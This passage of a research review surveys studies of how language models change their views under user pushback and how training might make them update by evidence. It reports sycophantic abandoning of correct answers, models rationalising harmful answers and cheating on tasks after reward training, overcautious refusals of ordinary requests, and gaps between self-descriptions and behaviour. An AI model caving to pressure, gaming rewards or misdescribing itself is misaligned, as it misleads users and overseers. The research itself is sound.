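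Geng and colleagues write in their summary that changes in models' actions align with changes in their stated views, but in their results they call the two partly misaligned, which fits the figures better. In debate, GPT-5 changed its stated views more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4 did, yet the two models changed their actions equally often. Stated views mostly changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A user who found a model's stated views stable after the early rounds could therefore miss later changes in its actions. Even if views and actions changed at similar rates, they might not agree, because the changes could concern different questions.

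Changing a view in response to facts doesn't violate the norm, but facts had only a slightly larger effect on GPT-5 than other kinds of persuasion. GPT-5 changed 73% of its stated views when the other model used facts, 66% when that model appealed to empathy, 64% when it cited support from high-status people and 63% when it appealed to social norms. An endorsement is usually much weaker evidence than relevant facts. The views concerned moral dilemmas, which empathy can be a good reason to reconsider, so the small difference is less concerning than it would be for factual questions.

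The reading experiments are harder to reconcile with the norm. In a smaller follow-up, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers on ten political topics after reading conservative texts. When the researchers blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences most similar in meaning to each topic, it still changed 83% to 90% of its answers. Grok 4 apparently didn't need the passages about a topic to change its view, and may have picked up a general political stance from the rest of the text. This would resemble the role-playing that Lampinen and colleagues proposed for their conversations. However, similarity in meaning is an imperfect guide to relevance, so some of the arguments that mattered may have remained. Grok 4 also changed 77% to 90% of its answers when it read only the sentences that had been blanked out.

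A person who repeats a claim adds no new evidence for it. A 2026 news release from the University of Arizona, *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, describes tests of seven older models in long conversations that contained repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to endorse them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. This is partly reasonable, since a model that knows less about a subject should give more weight to what others say about it, but that justifies being swayed by the first statement much more than by the tenth.

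Some of the models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the researchers call "reverberation". A flip rate that compares only the first and last answers would miss this if the model ended where it began. The persuasion tests are less informative. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the most persuadable, but mainly because it tended to give sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their errors when given a second chance, so a false answer given under pressure was often easy to reverse.

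The most recent large test concerns climate science. UNESCO and University College London presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026 (allAfrica, 2026). Models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). The researchers then disputed correct answers from 15 models by disagreeing, claiming to be experts and arguing from invented evidence. All 15 gave up a significant share of their answers, mostly at the first objection (Illingworth, 2026, *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*). Repeated challenges lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points (EconoTimes, 2026, *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies*).

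The three kinds of pressure test the norm to different degrees. A model can't always tell that evidence is invented or that a user isn't really a climate scientist, so losing some confidence after those messages could be reasonable. Plain disagreement gives a model much less reason to lose confidence, especially on established science, and that is where most of the answers changed.

The researchers challenged only correct answers, so the experiment can't show how many wrong answers the same objections would correct. Lee's rule suggests that this number wouldn't matter much here. If a model is right 90% of the time and abandons 31% of its right answers, it loses about 28 percentage points of accuracy, and correcting all its mistakes would regain only 10. This assumes that the 90% figure also holds for the models and questions in the pushback test.

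The published results don't give a figure for each model, so Illingworth ran 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about climate change and the same kinds of pressure. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by saying the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, and in four of those it stopped when Illingworth told it he was a climate scientist. Nine conversations per assistant are too few to rank them, and an assistant that stops contradicting a claim hasn't necessarily accepted it.

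## Training models to update better

Shapira and colleagues made models less sycophantic, but the same changes made them worse at accepting good corrections. Developers could also train a model on examples of good updating, or reward it for updating well. Unlike training on written norms, these methods never show the model a rule about when to change its mind.

### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

Good training examples require a task where researchers can calculate the correct update. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) uses flight booking. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which one a simulated user prefers.

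The user's preference on each of the four features takes one of five values, from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones. That makes 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, leaving out the one who doesn't care about any feature. A small program called the Bayesian Assistant starts by treating all of them as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out the users who would have chosen differently. It then averages the preferences of the remaining users and recommends the flight that best fits the average.

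Qiu and colleagues trained three open models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each possible user. They trained one version of each model to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations and another to recommend the flight the user actually preferred. The table shows how often the models picked the preferred flight after five rounds, when guessing would be right 33% of the time. The last column shows how often they would have picked the right flight if they had acted on what they said about the user.

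| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping | Flights, from stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% | 48% |
| | True answers | 61% | 53% | 61% | 64% |
| | Bayesian | 76% | 66% | 73% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| | True answers | 62% | 56% | 63% | 66% |
| | Bayesian | 75% | 65% | 70% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% | 34% |
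| | True answers | 53% | 48% | 66% | 36% |
| | Bayesian | 68% | 59% | 69% | 36% |

The Bayesian Assistant itself scored 81% on flights. Although it is often wrong in early rounds, models trained to imitate it did better than models trained on the true answers. This is probably because the true answer depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet, so two conversations with the same evidence can have different true answers. The Bayesian recommendation is a clearer example of how to use the evidence because it depends only on what the model has seen.

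The models were trained only on flights, so their gains on hotels and web shopping show that the training transferred to other tasks. The hotel task closely resembles the flight task, but the shopping task differs more because it used descriptions of real products. In every test, though, the model had to infer someone's tastes from up to five choices, so the results don't show whether the training would help a model respond to a new study or an objection to a factual claim.

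The trained models also kept improving from round to round when 500 people took the user's role, while the untrained models did not. But the untrained models did well from the start, because most people want similar things, such as cheap flights. The trained models even did better than the Bayesian Assistant, which assumes that users always choose in line with their preferences. People sometimes don't, and one inconsistent choice is enough to make the assistant rule out the right description of a user.

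For the last column of the table, the researchers asked the models questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and calculated which flight the answers implied. Gemma and Llama's stated beliefs improved along with their choices, although the training never included such questions. Qwen's choices improved from 37% to 68%, but its stated beliefs stayed nearly useless. So training can greatly improve how a model acts on evidence without making its stated beliefs much more accurate. These questions were about the user's preferences, and the researchers didn't ask the models how they would respond to further choices.

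### What the training changes inside the model

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the same trained models, mainly the Gemma versions. After Bayesian training, Gemma agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% after training on true answers. When the Bayesian-trained version disagreed, it usually favored the Assistant's second choice over its last. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version, as Bayes' rule requires.

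Probes could read beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions, and more accurately from the Bayesian one. To find out whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers replaced them. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the evidence pointed most strongly to, say, a preference for short flights, and blended this average into the model's activations in a different conversation. The recommendation should change in some cases and stay the same in others. The score averages the success rates for these two kinds of case, so a model that never changed its recommendation would score 50%.

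Gemma scored 77% after Bayesian training and 52% after training on true answers, so it partly used its beliefs in the first case and hardly used them in the second. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the true-answer version, because the researchers chose the layers and other settings to suit the Bayesian one. The effect was smaller in Llama, and Qwen scored close to chance. Since Qwen's stated beliefs didn't improve either, its better choices may not depend on beliefs of the kind these methods can detect.

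Two further tests separated the quality of the beliefs from how well the model used them. Putting the Bayesian version's beliefs into the true-answer version raised its score from 52% to 61%, still well below 77%. Applying the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule directly to the beliefs read with probes raised agreement with the Assistant from 69% to 78% for the true-answer version, but only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian one. The true-answer version therefore had useful information that it didn't use, while the Bayesian version was limited mainly by the accuracy of its beliefs.

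The trained model doesn't seem to keep a running belief that it revises after each round. When Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted Gemma's access to earlier rounds so that it would have to rely on such a belief, its agreement with the Assistant fell from 84% to 56%. It fell only to 68% under a restriction that let it draw on all earlier rounds at once. This fits Li and colleagues' view that models judge from the text they can reread. It also suggests that some of the benefit of training could disappear when an assistant drops or summarizes early parts of a long conversation.

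### Rewarding coherence

The flight task needs a program that supplies the right answer. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) instead used the model's own probabilities as the standard. They asked about outcomes such as a negotiation ending in a deal and, like Pal and colleagues, calculated the posterior that the model's own prior and likelihoods imply. The Bayesian error is the typical distance between this posterior and the one the model states.

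To measure sycophancy, they asked for the posterior in three ways. The neutral question asks the model to suppose that the evidence is true. In the other two versions, either a named third party or the user believes in the outcome because of that evidence. The extra influence of the user is

log-odds(credence when the user believes it) − log-odds(credence when a third party believes it)

This subtracts however much the model would shift toward anyone with that opinion. A second measure, the change in Bayesian error when the user's opinion is added, can be misleading by itself. Suppose a model's own numbers imply a posterior of 0.80, but its answer is 0.65. If the user's opinion pushes the answer to 0.78, the error falls, even though the opinion was a poor reason to update. In most of the models they tested, Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy increased the error where the model already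 updated too much and reduced it where the model updated too little.

They then trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, in two ways. For BayesSFT, they took the 600 neutral questions, 200 from each of three tasks, on which the model's posterior was already closest to the one Bayes' rule implied. They trained the model to give those same posteriors in all three versions of the question. For BayesDPO, they trained it on pairs of possible posteriors to prefer the more coherent one. They don't report how many pairs. The table gives the average shifts in log-odds towards the stated opinion, measured with a single answer and with five sampled answers.

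| Training | Third party (single) | Extra for user (single) | Total (single) | Third party (five) | Extra for user (five) | Total (five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Both methods significantly reduced the Bayesian error, but their effects on sycophancy were mixed. After BayesSFT, the user had little more influence on the model than a third party, mainly because third parties had gained influence. With five samples, the model's total shift was larger than before training. BayesDPO reduced the total shift on both measures.

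The training target is also questionable, because a model that learned it perfectly would give the same probability whether or not anyone, including an expert, had expressed an opinion.

Atwell and colleagues tested the trained model on the same three kinds of question used in training, and they don't mention keeping separate questions for the test. Each question was a single message, so the results don't show whether the benefits would last through a conversation.

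*From Drift to Coherence* uses a model's repeated answers to one question to train for a different kind of coherence, the martingale property, which requires the model's next probability to equal its current one on average. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%. If it answers A, its probability for A rises to 80%, and if it answers B, its probability for A falls to 50%. On average, its next probability for A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%, a predictable rise of eight percentage points with no new evidence.

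For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of common-sense questions, most of this drift occurred over the first five answers. The researchers could reduce it without training by sampling a few independent answers and putting them in the prompt. They also trained models with a penalty for drift, so that the probabilities would be stable from the first answer. This greatly reduced drift without lowering accuracy, and the stable probabilities were better calibrated, meaning they more closely matched how often the answers were right.

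But removing drift doesn't stop a model from being swayed by its own answers. Suppose the model in the example became certain of whichever option it had just given. Its average next probability for A would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, so it would show no drift, even though each answer moved its probability from 0.60 to either 1 or 0. A model with the commitment effect that Kumaran and colleagues found could therefore pass this test. The tests used ordinary multiple-choice questions and long runs of answers, but the model wrote all the new text in each run. They didn't include a user's objections or the model's description of how it updates.

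### Rewarding correct tracking of evidence

In May 2026, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, introduced BeliefTrack, a test of updating over several turns. In one task, the model has a list of possible rules, such as "ascending order", and learns whether particular sets of three numbers satisfy the hidden rule. In the other, it has a list of possible faults in an electrical circuit and receives instrument readings. At each turn, it must list every candidate that still fits the evidence, and a program checks the list. The test looks for three failures:

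- **Failed stay:** the new evidence is redundant, but the model gives a wrong list instead of keeping the correct one.
- **Failed update:** a correction replaces earlier evidence, but the model doesn't revise its list correctly.
- **Failed isolation:** the model gives the right list without irrelevant text but a wrong one with it. The added text might agree with the model, appeal to authority or put it under stress.

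The researchers first tried prompting the model to track valid evidence, ignore everything else, and bring back candidates when a correction removed the reason for excluding them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score was the number of candidates on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of them. If the correct list is A, B and C and the model gives B, C and D, it scores 2/4, or 0.5.

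Each training run used 750 to 1,260 conversations with redundant evidence or corrections, but none with irrelevant text. The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Method | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 60% | 84% | 43% | 63% | 95% |
| Prompt | 49% | 69% | 81% | 47% | 64% | 81% |
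| Training on rules | 6% | 8% | 19% | 20% | 21% | 35% |
| Training on circuits | 31% | 34% | 42% | 12% | 16% | 16% |

The prompt had little effect on most failures and made some more common. It helped the older Qwen2.5-7B more, but that model still failed in at least 79% of cases in five of the six columns. Reinforcement learning made every failure less common in both models, including on the task they hadn't trained on. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed.

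The absolute rates make the models look worse than they typically are, because a case counts as a failure if the model fails in any of several repeated runs. With five runs, for example, a model that failed 20% of runs would fail 67% of cases. The isolation rates for Qwen3.5-9B come from only 43 cases per task.

The transfer to irrelevant text matters most for pushback, since the model wasn't explicitly trained to ignore flattery or authority. It apparently learned to work from the evidence, so other influences affected it less. But the user's additions in BeliefTrack are irrelevant by design, whereas a real user's opinion or correction can be informative. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much may respond less to legitimate feedback. The candidate lists also don't contain probabilities, so the test can't show whether a model revises its beliefs too much or too little.

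Of these studies, BeliefTrack tests long conversations most directly. Untrained models failed more often as redundant evidence accumulated or when a correction came long after the original error. Training greatly reduced both problems, especially on the task the models were trained on. Xu and colleagues also asked models to rank the candidates. The untrained model sometimes ranked a correct candidate first but left it off its list, and training made such contradictions less common. Xu and colleagues didn't ask the models to predict how they would handle a correction.

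### Why better updating may not close the updating gap

Most of this training changes how far a model revises its belief, not how far it says it will. Suppose a piece of evidence should lower the log-odds of a claim by 1.2, and the model lowers them by 0.4 before training and by 1.2 afterward. If the model's forecast of its revision stays the same, the effect of training on the gap between the forecast and the actual revision depends entirely on what that forecast is.

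| Forecast shift | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the model already described good updating before training, and training made the description true. This could happen with Llama-3.3-70B, which predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pushback. Training it to keep its correct answers would close the gap without changing the prediction. In the second row, the model goes from updating less than it says it would to updating more than it says, by the same amount. In the last row, training makes an accurate description outdated.

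Training may also change a model's descriptions, but this isn't guaranteed. Plunkett and colleagues trained models only on choices, and the models could then partly report the preferences they had learned. However, Qwen's stated beliefs about flight users did not improve when its choices did.

BASIL comes closest to testing this. Its neutral question asks the model to suppose that the evidence is true, so the answer is a conditional forecast. The total shift in the BASIL table is the difference between that forecast and the model's credence when the user asserts the evidence and draws a conclusion from it. BayesDPO reduced this difference, while BayesSFT reduced it on one measure and increased it on the other. The difference is an imperfect measure of the updating gap, because the user adds an opinion to the evidence and the model may doubt that the evidence is true.

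Atwell and colleagues also asked the models to predict how many times out of ten they would say that the outcome was true. With the user's opinion in the prompt, the untrained Llama's direct probabilities moved towards the user by 1.16 in log-odds, but its predictions about its own answers moved away by 0.80. After BayesSFT, the direct probabilities moved towards the user by 0.78 and the predictions moved away by 1.05. The model had become more coherent, but its two kinds of answer disagreed almost as much as before. After BayesDPO, both moved towards the user, by 0.70 and 0.29 respectively.

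These figures come from one very small model, and the researchers didn't ask it the question ten times to check its predictions. They are still a reason to measure forecasts separately after training. If the forecasts are wrong, developers could train the model to make better ones. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report their preferences, and the reports became more accurate even for choices the training hadn't covered.

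## Whether training on written norms changes how models update

Developers also write guidelines for how their models should behave, including how to handle uncertainty and disagreement. A model that learned to recite these guidelines without following them would state a sound norm for updating its beliefs, but there would be a large gap between how it says it would update and how it does.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

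Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude's confidence should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when this puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies, and it shouldn't express more or less confidence than it has. It should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. It shouldn't give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone, which Anthropic calls "epistemic cowardice." Claude also shouldn't lie about itself or its reasoning, which would rule out giving an account of how it updates that it knows is false.

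These rules apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude can play a role or write a persuasive essay without breaking them. But a user who disputes a factual answer will normally take the reply as sincere. If Claude gave up a correct answer just to be agreeable, while its credence stayed the same, it would break these rules.

None of these passages specifies how much a model should update. An experimenter who wants to test them therefore has to supply a standard for, say, how far a credence of 0.90 should fall when a user objects for the third time.

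OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The blogger thezvi lists the rules of the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, with the level of authority OpenAI gave each one. "Don't be sycophantic" is a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" is a guideline. OpenAI explains in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that users and developers can override most of the document. A user who writes "just agree with me" may therefore be giving a legitimate instruction, so a fair test of the sycophancy rule should use opinions such as "I think you're wrong" instead.

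Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always comply. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. When OpenAI measured compliance with the text-only parts of the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100. That average covers many rules, so it doesn't show how well the models followed the one on sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. OpenAI had released the version of the Model Spec with that rule two months earlier.

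### Norms in the prompt

A developer can apply a norm without training by writing it into the prompt. Pal and colleagues tried this in experiments described earlier, as did Lee, and both had little success.

In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) did find that telling models to be open-minded affected whether they changed their minds. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o mini an open-mindedness level from 1 to 5 and a "belief box", a list of beliefs in the prompt with a strength for each. The beliefs concerned 46 ethical cases, such as whether an insurance agent who sells a policy is acting in bad faith. Each case came with two opposing arguments, one of which had won a debating game. The model started with one side's belief, read the other side's argument and reported whether it had changed its mind.

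Higher levels produced more changes of belief, both towards the winning side and away from it. The rule behind the prompt would lead us to expect this:

new strength = old strength + λ × force of the argument

Here λ is the agent's open-mindedness, from 0 to 1. Suppose a good argument has a force of 4 and a poor one a force of 1. At λ = 0.25 they move the belief by 1 and 0.25, and at λ = 1 by 4 and 1. A higher λ makes the model move further in response to both arguments, but the rule doesn't make it better at distinguishing good arguments from poor ones. The beliefs also came from the prompt, so the experiment may partly show that models can act out an assigned degree of open-mindedness, without showing that they revise their own views more readily.

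The models' self-descriptions poorly predicted the differences between them. Phi-4 scored lower than Llama for open-mindedness on a personality questionnaire at all five levels, but it changed its beliefs more often at the two highest levels.

Bilgin and colleagues compared the levels using a single counter-argument. In their four-round debates, they set every model being persuaded to the highest level. GPT-4o mini still never gave up its belief about an ethical case against one, two or three opponents, while Phi-4 did so in 31% to 41% of debates. The belief had won the debating game, so keeping it may have been right, but the same instruction had very different effects on the two models.

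Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, found that small models followed safety instructions less as more text came after the instructions, while a trained add-on based on Anthropic's constitution remained effective.

### Training on documents about a norm

In synthetic document training, a developer trains a model on many generated texts that describe a rule or show characters following it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this and related methods on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's test score but not its results in separate audits.

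Teaching a model how others should act can change how it acts itself, even in situations the training didn't depict. By analogy, documents about how to weigh an objection might change how a model responds to one. But these experiments tested ethical conduct, not updating. One weakness of the analogy is that a model can often recognize the forbidden act in an ethical dilemma, but may not recognize that it is breaking any rule when it gives a user's opinion too much weight. Shapira and colleagues' models gave way even when they knew that only an independent grader would see the answer, which suggests that they were misjudging evidence, an error that a rule against flattery wouldn't correct.

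Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, examined what happens when later training works against the written rules. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The last two made it easy to check whether the model had learned the text. They trained the model first on documents about the rules, then on answers that followed them, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which another model judged whether each answer complied.

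The model learned the preferences almost perfectly. When the constitution gave a reason for its rules, the model cited that reason to explain its choices. Honesty, the rule closest to an epistemic norm, was harder to teach. On MASK, a test of lying under pressure, the lying rate fell during the first two stages but returned almost to its original level after the third.

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the model when it broke the rule against harm by answering harmful requests that they had rewritten as mathematics problems. The table gives the share of these requests that received a seriously harmful answer.

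| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 82% | about the same as the next row |
| Trained on the constitution | 60% | about the same as the row above |
| Trained on the constitution, which was still rewarded on some prompts | lower than 60% | 65% |

The constitution slowed the change but didn't prevent it. A version trained without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the rule doesn't seem to have caused the delay.

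The models trained on the constitution could still recall their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade is "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model's reasoning included this kind of argument in 34% of its harmful answers. Reminding the models of their constitution didn't restore their refusals.

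In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks that took many steps. Models trained on the constitution still learned to cheat, even when the researchers mixed in single-reply questions that rewarded honest answers about not gaming a metric. On text tasks unlike the programming ones, models trained on the constitution cheated about half as often as the original model.

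Training that rewards a model for winning users' approval could undermine a norm about updating in a similar way. The model might still say that it changes its view only for evidence, but come to count a user's insistence as evidence. The experiment makes this more plausible, but it used one fairly small model and deliberately artificial rewards, and it didn't measure belief change.

Explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference here. Models trained on bare rules, on rules that the constitution simply assigned, and on rules derived from a pro-American value behaved similarly. Earlier, *Model Spec Midtraining* found that explanations made models less likely to reinterpret their rules, but it didn't put those models through training that rewarded breaking the rules.

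### Training statements and behaviour to agree

Document training leaves the model to connect what it has read with what it does. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) reward that connection directly. They ask a model to describe how it handles a class of requests and, in a separate prompt, to respond to a request from that class. The model cannot see either answer while writing the other. A program or another judge then scores how well the description predicts or fits the response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring pairs more likely.

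A mismatch between the two can be repaired from either end, and a setting λ controls the balance:

total loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

Training changes only the explanation when λ is 0 and only the behaviour when λ is 1. The method scores a set of explanations by comparing each with the model's most likely response, and a set of responses by comparing each with the model's most likely explanation.

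A test with 100 imaginary coins shows how the reward works. The model had learned to write sequences of flips for named coins whose rates of heads ranged from 10% to 90%. Its explanation was a stated probability of heads, and the reward was the log-likelihood of the flips it had written, given that probability. If it wrote seven heads in ten flips, stating 0.7 would score −6.1, 0.5 would score −6.9 and 0.9 would score −7.6, so the model would score highest by describing its own flips accurately.

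Before this training, the model couldn't state the probabilities of coins for which it had seen only flips. Training on 40 of those coins also improved its statements about ten others that it had never had to describe. For those ten, the agreement between stated and actual frequencies rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Training on the true probabilities of the 40 coins worked about as well. Unlike the self-forecasts of caving described earlier, these reports concern a rate over many replies and improved on new cases, though a coin's bias is a much simpler tendency than caving.

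Pres and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on requests that tested its safety rules. The explanations were now short written rules, so a panel of language-model judges with different ethical outlooks scored whether each response complied. The researchers tested whether the explanations were informative by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict refusals with and without them. The gain in the table is the share of the possible improvement in its predictions that the explanations provided, as in Mayne and colleagues' experiments. The next column covers requests that the model should refuse according to the explanation.

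| What training changed | Gain from explanation | Expected refusals that occurred | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% | 15% |
| Explanation | 0.81 | 92% | somewhat under 15% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |

Changing the model's explanations made them much better for predicting its behaviour. Changing the behaviour made the model safer, but predictions were then less accurate with its explanations than without them. Pres and colleagues suggest that this was because the explanations stayed vague, and Gemini and the judges interpreted them differently. The safer model also refused 10% of ordinary requests, up from 1%.

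It isn't clear how much the model's stated rules contributed to its better behaviour. A comparison version, whose judges scored responses without seeing any rule, did slightly better on the expected refusals than the version trained to follow its own rules.

To test whether the training generalized, the researchers left out two specific principles and two whole categories of request. The judges found the model's statements and responses more consistent on all of these, whether the training had changed the statements or the responses. But the judges' score was also the training reward, so the model may partly have learned how to score well with them. Gemini's predictions are stronger evidence because Gemini was not used in the training.

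When a model doesn't update the way it says it does, training can change either its description or its behaviour, and the choice affects how sycophantic it becomes. Suppose a model says it never gives way but abandons 30% of its correct answers when users object without giving a reason. Training it to describe its behaviour accurately would make it honest about the 30% but no less sycophantic. Training it to act as it says would teach it to stand firm. If its stated norm were to defer to every user, however, that second method would make it more sycophantic.

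The training data would also need both objections that deserve a change of mind and ones that don't. In an early version, models often settled on "be safe" as a rule for everything, which was consistent with their behaviour but predicted little. Qwen3-8B rarely refused anything, so its training gave little information about when it would refuse. Likewise, a model trained only on bad objections could earn full reward for saying "I stand by my answers" without learning when to give them up.

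### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models self-knowledge by training each on records of how often it had answered "yes" to groups of questions, then tested them on new groups. The table gives the correlation between the models' forecasts and their behaviour before and after training, for saying yes and for caving, which the training didn't cover. The caving forecasts came from a description alone. The middle column gives the average amount by which training changed the tendency itself.

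| Model | Saying yes: before | Saying yes: after | Change in behaviour | Caving: before | Caving: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

All four models got better at forecasting the tendency they had been trained on, but their forecasts of caving did not consistently improve. For two of the models, the caving forecasts ended up in the wrong direction.

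The training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to forecast. A record of that behaviour made before training may be wrong afterwards, and training on a new record could change the behaviour again. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because the process is finished only when the model's description and behaviour still match after training. Gemma was close to that point after one round.

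They write that the forecasts of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, partly described its old behaviour. Their correlations support that explanation better for Qwen, whose new forecasts matched its old behaviour (0.95) more closely than its new behaviour (0.85). Llama's forecasts matched its new behaviour (0.93) more closely than its old (0.74). A model's forecasts can therefore lag behind a change in its behaviour, but sometimes they change with it.

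A model's forecasts of its own behaviour can also improve without better self-knowledge. On a test of demographic bias, training raised the correlation between Llama's forecasts and its behaviour by 0.22. But training also made Llama behave more like other models, which raised the correlation between their average behaviour and Llama's by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 might reflect knowledge specific to Llama. This remainder was positive for all four models.

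More training of the kind that Binder and colleagues used didn't help Llama predict its general tendencies. After 30,000 examples, its accuracy at predicting features of its next reply rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation for its forecasts of its general behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

### How to test a norm about updating

None of these experiments trains a model on a norm about belief and then follows its credence through a long conversation. An experiment that did so could train several copies of one model on different material:

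- documents that explain and illustrate "I change my view for evidence, not for pressure"
- documents that teach the opposite, that a good assistant defers to its user
- documents of the same style and length about something unrelated, since any further training may change behaviour
- examples of good updating without a written rule, such as Qiu and colleagues' flight recommendations

If the content of the norm matters, the first two copies should move in opposite directions. Each kind of training needs several runs. Khursheed and colleagues trained only once on each constitution, so they couldn't tell small effects of the text from chance. The training documents should also avoid the subjects and types of conversation in the test.

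In separate sessions, the researchers would first ask each copy for its norm, for its forecasts after particular pieces of evidence, and for its forecast after repeated objections. They would ask the same questions about AI assistants in general. The test itself could run for ten turns on claims with a calculable answer, such as which of two bags a series of coloured balls came from. Some turns would supply a ball and others only an objection from a user who, the model has learned, objects to true and false claims equally often. These objections carry no evidence. For claims that are true, the researchers could then fit

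change in log-odds = β × (change the evidence warrants) + γ × (number of objections)

A model that followed the norm would have a β of 1 and a γ of 0. With a γ of −0.4, five bare objections would take a credence of 0.90 down to 0.55. Here are some invented results, with the effect per objection that the model forecasts in the last column:

| Result | β | γ | Forecast γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
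| The model follows the norm | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| It resists evidence as well as pressure | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| It yields more to both | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Only its self-description improves | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

If a test counted only abandoned answers, a model that resists everything would score well, which is the risk Shapira and colleagues identified. A model that yields to everything would score well on a test that measured only the response to evidence, and Bilgin and colleagues' more open-minded agents may have yielded in this way. Measuring only the updating gap for objections would favor a model that still gives way but admits it.

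The researchers could then train each copy further with rewards for user approval and repeat every measurement, including the forecasts. They should also read the models' reasoning, because a copy might start describing a fifth identical objection as new evidence while still claiming to follow the norm.
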